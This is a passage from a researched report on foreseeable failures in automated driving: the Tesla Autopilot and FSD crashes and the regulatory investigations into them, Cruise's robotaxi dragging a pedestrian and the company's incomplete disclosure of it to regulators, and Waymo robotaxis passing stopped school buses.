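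The alerts were also slow. In the version NHTSA described, the car first showed a visual reminder after the driver's hands had been off the wheel for a period that depended on the speed, the road and the traffic. A chime followed 15 seconds later and a louder one 10 seconds after that. If the driver did not respond within another five seconds, the car gradually slowed down in its lane. At 74 mph, a car covers more than 3,200 feet in those 30 seconds. This schedule could do very little about a driver who looked at a phone for six seconds, though it could help with one who had fallen asleep on an empty freeway.

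Walter Huang's crash in Mountain View, California, shows that a driver can know about a specific Autopilot hazard and still not be watching when it recurs. On March 23, 2018, his Model X steered out of its lane where a freeway divided, sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds, well within the time Autopilot allowed. Huang had previously told people close to him that the car steered toward that barrier.

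### The truck crossing the road

The crash near Williston involved a second hazard, which the industry already understood. In 2011, a research project sponsored by NHTSA reported that automatic emergency braking systems could not respond reliably in tests to a vehicle crossing from the side. According to the report, which NHTSA quotes, a crossing target was "usually recognized very late or not at all prior to impact." The researchers did not expect a solution soon, partly because making the systems more sensitive to crossing vehicles would cause more false alarms.

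On May 7, 2016, a tractor-trailer crossed the highway in front of Joshua Brown's Model S, and neither he nor the car braked. He had set the cruising speed to 74 mph less than two minutes earlier. The truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, or about 760 feet at that speed. A car braking at 0.7 g from that speed stops in about 260 feet, so he had ample room to stop even with a slow reaction.

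The car worked as designed. Its emergency braking required matching detections from the camera and the radar. The camera's software was trained to recognize vehicles using images of their rear ends, and the side of a trailer was not a valid target. The radar was set up to detect vehicles traveling in the same direction as the car. NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes, and neither responded effectively to a crossing vehicle. None of the dozen manufacturers it surveyed had designed a 2016 or earlier model to brake for one.

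Tesla's braking was therefore no worse than its competitors' in this respect. But Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and the company said Autosteer was for highways with a center divider. The car did not enforce these limits and would steer itself on any road with markings it could follow. The BMW manual of the time stated that its cruise control did not slow for cross traffic, while Tesla's listed a few situations in which its features might fail and then warned that they might fail "for many other reasons."

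In September 2017, the NTSB reached a different conclusion from NHTSA's. It named the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's overreliance on automation as the causes, and said Tesla's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods on a road Autopilot was not meant for. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The board asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way to sense whether drivers were paying attention. By February 2020, Tesla was the only one of the six that had not replied.

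A similar crash happened on March 1, 2019, when a truck pulled across a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, in front of Jeremy Banner's Model 3. The truck driver had allegedly gone through a stop sign, according to WUWF's *Court shields Tesla from punitive damages* (2025). The car hit the middle of the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed Banner. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier, and the car had detected no hands on the wheel for nearly eight of those seconds. The alerts came too late to help him. Banner seems to have let go of the wheel almost at once, so the crash doesn't fit the pattern of attention declining gradually over half an hour.

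A third such crash happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y on Autopilot hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. An attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it, according to NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot crashes, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

Before the Williston crash, separate documents described the braking limit and the inattentive driver, but nobody seems to have published a description of the two together. An official reconstruction of the crash then described the whole sequence. The regulator, the safety board and Tesla had therefore foreseen the deaths in Delray Beach and Warrenton in detail.

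Florida courts disagreed on whether this made Tesla reckless. In 2023, a trial judge ruled that Banner's family could seek punitive damages, finding it reasonable to conclude that the company knew Autopilot did not detect cross traffic. An appeals court overturned the ruling in February 2025, WUWF reported. Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for conduct close to manslaughter, so the reversal doesn't imply that the crash was unforeseeable.

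### From "no defect" to a recall

NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It closed the investigation in April 2024 with nearly the opposite conclusion from its first investigation. NHTSA wrote in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that a weak system for keeping drivers engaged had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes."

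Investigators had reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Of the other 467, 211 were frontal collisions with something in the car's path that an attentive driver could have avoided or made less severe. Another 145 involved a loss of grip, often on wet roads. In the remaining 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

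The analysis of frontal collisions addressed what the 2017 report had left open. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the crashes. The time was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers were meeting Tesla's own criteria for engagement when they crashed.

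These results are consistent with the claim that long distractions are uncommon. Seven-second lapses may be a tiny share of the times drivers look away and still account for many of the crashes, since a driver who looks back after one second usually has time to react. An event that is uncommon for one driver also happens often across a large fleet. The 2017 investigation covered 43,781 vehicles, and the later one covered 2,031,220, about 46 times as many.

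NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier." Autopilot was easy to switch on and took a great deal of control, but it required little of the driver. It also discouraged drivers from steering, because Autosteer resisted manual steering and then switched off, while the cruise control stayed on. In the other systems NHTSA tested, lane centering paused when the driver adjusted the steering and then resumed by itself.

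In some cases, the torque check added a risk as well as failing to show whether the driver was paying attention. A driver had to turn the wheel slightly to pass the check, but turning it a little harder canceled Autosteer. In the more detailed part of the review, investigators counted 55 crashes in which the driver appeared to have canceled Autosteer without noticing. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

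Tesla filed a recall in December 2023, after the agency presented its findings. The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse."

### Tesla's defense and the 40 percent figure

Tesla has always answered that the driver is responsible, and this position has some merit, because every driver in these crashes could have looked up. Tesla also told owners in the manual to stay attentive, and the screen showed a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel every time they switched on Autosteer.

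Tesla made a stronger defense in its August 2025 motion to overturn a jury verdict, arguing that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while making countless others safer (Tesla, 2025). If that is true of Autopilot, restricting it could lead to more deaths. The argument depends on whether cars with Autopilot crash less. The best-known evidence came from the regulator, NHTSA, which calculated in 2017 that the rate of crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer.

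The report's footnotes weaken the claim. The agency compared all miles driven before and after the installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot. Only about a third of the cars had been driven before they had the system. Tesla was also updating its automatic emergency braking over the same period, which could have reduced crashes by itself.

Randy Whitfield, a statistician at the consultancy Quality Control Systems, sued to obtain NHTSA's data and published his analysis in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). For many cars, some of the mileage from before Autosteer was installed was missing. The missing miles inflated the earlier crash rate, which made the later rate look like an improvement. Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage for both periods, and their rate rose by 59 percent after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes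 with airbag deployment per million miles.

Tesla objected, correctly, that Whitfield had discarded most of the fleet. He had kept only 13 percent of the cars. His result still shows that the 40 percent reduction depended on how the agency had treated missing data. It is not good evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous, because the cars he kept may not be typical.

Tesla's later statistics have other gaps. Its cars mostly report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. A damaged antenna or poor phone connection can also stop a car from reporting. A fair comparison would also have to account for road type, since drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. The dispute has continued with Tesla's newer software. Carscoops' *Tesla Says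 FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports that senators asked the company for evidence.

### The Benavides verdict

For years, lawsuits against Tesla over automated driving ended in settlements or dismissals. In 2025, a jury in Miami became the first federal jury to decide a case about a fatal Autopilot crash. The crash happened on April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, when George McGee dropped his phone while driving his Model S and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The collision killed her and severely injured him.

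The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company in the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

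The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Autopilot operated on a road it was not meant for, it monitored the driver only through the steering wheel, and the emergency braking did not respond to objects outside the lane. The first two closely match advice NHTSA published in 2014 and the safety board's recommendations after Williston.

Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified a single comparable 2019 car with all the features they wanted. This may be true, but the argument depends largely on requiring all three features in one car. General Motors had been selling two of them since 2017 in Super Cruise, which used a camera to monitor the driver's face and worked only on mapped, divided highways.

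Tesla's argument about causation is stronger. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. A driver who reaches for a phone at 62 mph might also do so in an ordinary car. The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot had encouraged him to think he could do so safely. One crash can't settle that question, so the case is weaker evidence about complacency than the repeated collisions with trucks, in which drivers had left all the driving to the car.

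### The name

Tesla's name "Autopilot" was an issue from the start. In 2017, NHTSA noted that other jurisdictions had raised concerns about the name, but said the question was outside the scope of its investigation. In 2024, NHTSA wrote that the name suggests drivers are not in control and may lead them to trust the system too much. Competitors generally used more modest words, such as "assist."

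California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving." In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive and threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The change may help new buyers, but it can't undo the expectations existing owners already have of the system.

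### Did the recall work?

Tesla sent out the recall as a software update. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 vehicles had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is nearly 99 percent, far more than would be expected if owners had to visit a garage. But the figure only measures how many cars have the update.

The update made the warnings larger and higher on the screen in some models, and checked attention more strictly when a car approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway. It also increased monitoring just after the driver switched on Autopilot, which was when Banner had died almost five years earlier. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts would lose Autopilot for a week. Owners could also choose a setting in which canceling the steering canceled the cruise control too, so the car would slow noticeably.

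Within five months of Tesla's software update, the regulator was investigating whether it had helped. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, listed 20 crashes of updated cars, covering all three crash types from the agency's earlier investigation. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in the timing of the first warnings before and after the update. The setting meant to stop drivers from unknowingly canceling the automated steering was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new driver monitoring after releasing it.

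The 20 crashes alone don't show that the recall failed, because nobody can tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. The agency asked Tesla for those mileages. The update's design gives more reason to doubt the recall, because it still let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, with stricter warnings. The Williston recommendations had called for restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, which is a stronger control than warnings.

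### Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (FSD) also works on city streets, where it turns at intersections and responds to traffic lights. Tesla classes it as Level 2, so the driver must still supervise everything. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, there were three federal investigations into FSD by March 2026, including one into how Tesla reports crashes.

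Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. Sun glare, fog and dust can blind cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when they were impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024, and began work on an improvement the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes.

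A document titled "Radar Saves Us," which Tesla gave investigators, may show what the company's engineers expected. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA called it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The agency has asked for the emails and test records behind it. The document's contents are not public, so although the title suggests that engineers had warned against removing radar, it could equally concern an old feature or a single test.

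The second investigation began in October 2025 and is about cars breaking traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Cars drove through red lights, in some cases after coming to a complete stop, and moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. Several incidents took place at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the fault may be repeatable.

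In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 vehicles, partly because FSD might go straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane. The new investigation includes reports of cars doing the same thing.

These incidents also show a limit of driver monitoring that was not apparent in the Autopilot crashes. In Williston, the car failed to react to a truck that had been in view for seven seconds, and an attentive driver could have intervened. Drivers have much less time to respond when a car waits properly at a red light and then suddenly drives off. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. If they did not, even a perfect attention monitor would not remove the hazard.

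The number of reported crashes has kept growing. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in a record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in federal filings. The totals are hard to interpret because they depend on how many cars use the software and how far they drive. Parts of the federal records are also redacted, and without an account of what the car and driver did, nobody outside Tesla and federal regulators can compare a crash with earlier warnings.

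### The five questions

1. *Did anyone foresee the failure?* Yes, in kind, long before Autopilot existed. Researchers had also described the braking system's inability to handle crossing vehicles in 2011. Williston supplied the full sequence in 2016, so the similar deaths in 2019 and 2023 were foreseen in detail.

2. *Who foresaw it?* Psychologists, General Motors, Google and NHTSA's researchers foresaw the inattention, and so did Tesla's engineers. From 2017 the NTSB was also telling Tesla which controls it wanted.

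3. *Did the developer's own analysis contain it?* Yes. Tesla told the regulator that it had considered distraction, sleep and use on unsuitable roads. For the camera failures in FSD, the answer may lie in documents the agency has requested.

4. *How severe and how likely did that analysis rate it?* Tesla's ratings are not public. The nearest substitute is the regulator's phrase "uncommon, but foreseeable," which described the likelihood for a fleet of fewer than 44,000 cars. Nobody appears to have revised it publicly as the fleet grew, until the crashes themselves forced a second look.

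5. *Which control did the developer assign to it, and did the control hold?* Tesla relied on instructions, a torque check and escalating alerts. They failed in at least 13 fatal crashes, including some in which the driver had satisfied the check. Tesla left the choice of road to the driver, although the car could have restricted it.

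## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

Uber and Tesla both relied on a person in the car to handle whatever the software missed. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had no one in the robotaxi that hit a woman in San Francisco at about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona did not watch the car continuously and stepped in only when its software sent a request for help.

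Another driver's car hit the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where the robotaxi ran into her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Although the robotaxi's collision with her followed from a rare chain of events, the dragging followed from a design decision that every maker of driverless cars has to make about what the car should do after it hits someone.

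Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator after redacting long passages of Exponent's. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the reports' timelines and criticized the car's design. Philip Koopman is a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and, as he told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), the main author of the safety standard UL 4600. He therefore has a stake in how seriously developers take the standard.

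### The first impact

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Nissan on the left. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross at the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. During the 2.6 seconds she was in the robotaxi's lane, the car accelerated toward her from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

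The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Cruise's software had been tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian accurately, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's route, not with each other. Koopman (2024), a set of conference slides, calls the Nissan's collision "readily predictable," and the paths the software predicted support that claim.

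The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and the robotaxi's tracking of her became intermittent. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 21.5 feet ahead of the car, which was traveling at 18.4 mph. The software detected that something was in the road but sent the brake command only 0.25 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

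### Could the car or a human have avoided her?

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if the software had called for braking the moment she landed. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet takes a steady deceleration of just over 0.5 g, well within what ordinary brakes can do even if they take a moment to respond. But this calculation gives the software no time to work out what has landed in front of the car. Cruise's software took about half a second. Koopman (2024) accepts in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that some delay may be necessary. Uber's engineers had faced the same trade-off between fast braking and false alarms.

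A human driver who first reacted when the pedestrian landed would have hit her without braking, because drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, according to Exponent. A driver who reacted to the Nissan hitting her would have had a better chance of avoiding her, but Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably still have hit her. It assumed a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, followed by 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking.

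Exponent's figures suggest that whether a human would have hit the pedestrian depends heavily on the driver. By a rough calculation, someone who braked 2 seconds after the Nissan's collision would have stopped about 10 feet short of her. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would have hit her at about 10 mph, and one who took 3 seconds would not have braked before impact. Some drivers would also not have seen the first collision because of glare or the pillar beside the windshield.

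So it is fair to say that many careful drivers would have hit her. Cruise went further when it released the reports, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her." Exponent made a similar claim in its summary, that the car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation. If the car could still stop from 21.5 feet away, it could certainly have stopped from about 75 feet, its distance from her when the Nissan hit her.

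Koopman argues that the robotaxi should have slowed down even earlier, because California law requires drivers to reduce speed when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. He thinks the rule applied even though the pedestrian was crossing against the signal. Police cited both her and the Nissan's driver, who fled, and judged the driver most at fault. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith worries that people now remember only that a driverless car dragged a pedestrian, and forget that a person hit her first (Smith, *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*).

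### How a safety feature caused the second harm

After a fault or a crash, an automated car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Despite the name, a stopped car can still be dangerous. If it stops in a traffic lane, another vehicle may hit it, and it may block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had complained for months about stalled robotaxis blocking emergency crews. Pulling over clears the lane but requires the car to move after the fault or crash.

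After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over by estimating the collision's severity, partly from the type of object and which side of the car hit it. In this crash, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The software instead classified the crash as a side impact, which it treated as less severe, and responded by pulling over to the edge of the outermost lane.

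The front bumper hit the woman, but the software recorded a side impact. It located collisions using the last tracked positions of nearby objects. She was so close to the car that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and began to pull over 0.05 seconds later. It was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move. But Cruise's map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. One of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

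The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because its software misdiagnosed the problem. Her body was holding the car back, so its wheels turned at different speeds. The software interpreted the difference as a malfunction and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. The map is arguably an exception, since it was wrong. Otherwise, the crash fits the pattern of the Tempe crash, in which every part worked as designed. The standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure.

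According to Exponent, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person when choosing how to respond to a collision. Its failure to recognize the woman as a pedestrian therefore made no difference to the dragging. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a side collision even when it assumed it might have hit a person. If a cyclist had fallen against the side of the car and slid underneath, the car could have identified the side impact correctly and still pulled over.

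Koopman proposes that after such a crash a car should instead stay where it is until a person has checked the scene. Remote operators connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Waiting on a fast highway could expose a car to a second collision, but the speed limit here was 25 mph, and a few seconds in the lane would have added little risk. Koopman suspects that Cruise had its cars pull over immediately because of the complaints about blocked streets. The reason may be in Cruise's design documents. Exponent reviewed the company's justification for where its cars could pull over, but Cruise blacked out the passage that follows.

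Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its in-car safety operators too early. The evidence from Tempe gives reason to doubt that an operator would have prevented the first impact. But an operator could have stopped the dragging, because even one as distracted as the operator in Tempe would have felt the car run over someone.

### What people had foreseen

Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the crash scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical," but in the messages, which Luu transcribed from screenshots in the law firm's report, those remarks were only about the first impact. After a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Alicia Fenrick, Cruise's deputy general counsel, objected to the idea that a robotaxi should predict another driver's hit-and-run and brake for it. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, replied that the officials "tend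 to ask insane hypotheticals." In the same exchange, Fenrick wrote that a "bigger concern" was that no regulator had noticed that the car moved after running over the woman.

Their objection has some force, because no public document from before the crash describes a car throwing a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. Koopman calls such events "quite foreseeable," but he wrote that after one had happened, and Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight are a reason to discount his judgment. But a developer could reasonably have anticipated the more general case of a person suddenly appearing in the lane.

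An analyst could have predicted the dragging without imagining the Nissan. Hitting a child who runs out between parked cars, or a cyclist who falls, raises the same question of whether the car should move afterward. STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands, leads directly to this question. An analyst using it would ask when the command "pull over" could cause harm, and one of the plainest answers is when a person is under the car.

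Twenty-two months before the crash, ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report from the United Nations telecommunications agency, discussed a version of this question called the "Molly problem." It concerns what should happen after an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. The researchers surveyed the public about three duties based on an international road traffic convention: stopping at the scene, calling the police and recording the accident. Most respondents expected automated cars to do all three. The report notes that developers and policymakers had "almost never contemplated" the subject. It also notes that a car first has to detect that it has hit someone.

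The robotaxi largely failed to meet that expectation. It recorded the crash but stayed stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. According to Koopman, nothing indicates that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although the remote operators knew that the car had hit a pedestrian. A bystander called about two minutes later. The second harm was of the general kind described in the Molly scenario, but the scenario doesn't include a person trapped under the car or a car that starts moving again.

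Cruise also had UL 4600 to work from, which Uber had lacked in 2018. Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019) was nearly identical to the first edition of 2020, and UL published a second edition in March 2022. Each requirement comes with a list of prompts to keep developers from missing something important, as Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explained. With such a list, a team relies less on its own imagination. But a prompt can only make a team consider a question, and Cruise had evidently considered how its cars should respond to collisions. It ranked collisions by severity and assigned a maneuver to each, but the maneuver it chose for side impacts was the problem.

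More specific advice came in 2025, when SAE International published a best-practice guide to the decisions a driverless car makes just after a crash. A federal inquiry into a Waymo robotaxi that hit a child also covers the car's "post-impact response," according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026).

In November 2023, The Intercept reported that Cruise's internal safety documents had warned that its cars might not take extra care around children, and that Cruise had encountered too few children on the road to estimate the risk well. The company replied that it gave children the highest safety priority. The report suggests that Cruise would keep driverless cars on the road with a known hazard whose likelihood it could not estimate well. It doesn't show that anyone at Cruise foresaw the dragging, which was a different hazard.

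### How Cruise handled the aftermath

Cruise's contractors learned of the dragging long before its managers did. One remote operator recalled seeing the woman "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. Yet Cruise first logged the crash as minor. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, sent the first known internal message about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed.

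By then, Cruise was preoccupied with news stories that blamed its car and didn't mention the Nissan. Senior leaders decided that morning not to correct the company's public statement. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman, and showing them a video that ended at the impact.

Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions. Before the meeting with NHTSA, Fenrick had called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". At the meeting, Wood played the video over a poor home internet connection, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the movement. According to Luu's notes, someone there remarked that moving was the last thing anyone would want to do with a pedestrian under the car. Attendees disagree about who said this, but one Cruise employee wrote in their notes that it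 was Wood, who knew the car had dragged the pedestrian.

DMV officials say Cruise never showed them the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played, or tried to play, the whole video, and that connection problems may well have hidden the end from them. That afternoon, San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video without interruptions and asked about the car's movement. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although the agency requires a description of what happens after a crash.

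Poor disclosure was a safety problem as well as a legal one. On October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the cars detected people underneath them or beyond the area closest to the car. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided the data did not justify grounding it. Vogt called the crash an "edge case." Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's roads for three more weeks, while the officials who could have stopped them lacked a clear account of the crash.

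Vogt's reasoning had some basis, because this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. That record is evidence that such collisions were rare, but it also means that Cruise had almost no real-world evidence of what its cars did after hitting a pedestrian beyond this case, in which the car dragged her.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide. On November 2 it recalled 950 vehicles to update their software and filed a third report with NHTSA, the first to describe the dragging. Vogt resigned, other executives left, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce.

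Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, among other failings. Smith thinks Quinn Emanuel was too lenient about Cruise's dealings with the press, since Cruise's leaders chose not to correct a false impression. Luu argues that Cruise's conduct would be normal at a large technology company, and perhaps more open than usual. That may be true, but unlike most technology companies, Cruise needed a regulator's permission to test its product on the public.

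NHTSA alleged that the incomplete reports broke its crash-reporting rules, while Cruise maintained that it had done a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise settled in September 2024 for $1.5 million. Two months later, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million.

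Koopman argues that Cruise's communication after the crash did more than the crash itself to force the company to shut down its operations in 2023. The timing supports him, since the DMV left Cruise's permits in place for three weeks after the crash and suspended them only after its officials concluded that Cruise had misled them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

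### How far to trust the investigations

Quinn Emanuel represented Cruise and General Motors. The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It learned about the two remote operators only after the layoffs. One declined an interview, and the other did not respond. Smith points out that the firm's report contains almost nothing about General Motors' own discussions, that Exponent is known for working with defendants, and that Cruise blacked out even the number of cameras on the car.

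Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. If so, the findings that damage Cruise are more credible than those that excuse it. Exponent's statement that an attentive human would not have driven on after the impact is therefore stronger evidence than its suggestion that the first impact was unavoidable.

### The five questions

1. *Did anyone foresee the failure?* For the first impact, only in the general sense that people can suddenly enter a lane. The 2021 Molly problem foresaw the second harm in kind. No public document from before the crash describes a robotaxi pulling over with someone underneath.

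2. *Who foresaw it?* Researchers working with the ITU raised the question of what a driverless car should do after hitting someone. Cruise's engineers had also planned for collisions with people, or their software would not have had a response to one.

3. *Did the developer's own analysis contain it?* In part. It covered collisions with pedestrians and where the car could stop afterward. Whether it covered a person under the car is not public.

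4. *How severe and how likely did that analysis rate it?* The software rated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one. Cruise's only public estimate of likelihood came in its recall filing, after the crash: without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

5. *Which control did the developer assign to it, and did the control hold?* The pullover was itself a control, meant to protect against the dangers of a car stopped in traffic. It worked as designed and injured the woman further. Remote assistance could have been a second control, but Cruise had not designed the car to wait for it.

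## Waymo's school bus violations and stalled robotaxis, 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, is a harder test of hazard analysis than Uber or Cruise. It had published its safety methods years before its robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses in 2025. That December, its cars also blocked streets across San Francisco during a power cut.

### What Waymo had published

In October 2020, Waymo described how it decides whether its software is ready for the road. Its engineers combine hazard analysis with simulation, staged tests and monitoring of cars in service. Managers then weigh the results together, because the company thinks no single measure can show that a car is safe enough.

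Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described the company's safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The case's top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk," which allows for some risk and leaves the company to judge how much is reasonable. They sorted hazards into those in the design of the hardware and software, those in how the car drives, and those that arise from running a service. They also expected to revise the case as they checked the estimates made before release against how the cars performed in service.

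These papers explain the method, but Waymo has not published the full hazard lists that the method produced. Outsiders can more easily check whether the company followed its process after a failure than what it had predicted.

### The school buses

In every US state, drivers coming from either direction must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on a two-lane road without a median, as Blad explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm.

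On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, describes the incident. The regulator had opened an investigation in October because of a news report about this one car.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had much more evidence because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, as School Transportation News reported. In a letter dated November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers told Waymo they had counted 19 illegal passes since August, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo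 keep its cars off the streets in the early morning and late afternoon on school days. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included a feature meant to keep the car out of the way of "priority vehicles," including public buses and school buses. A new version, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes registered that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

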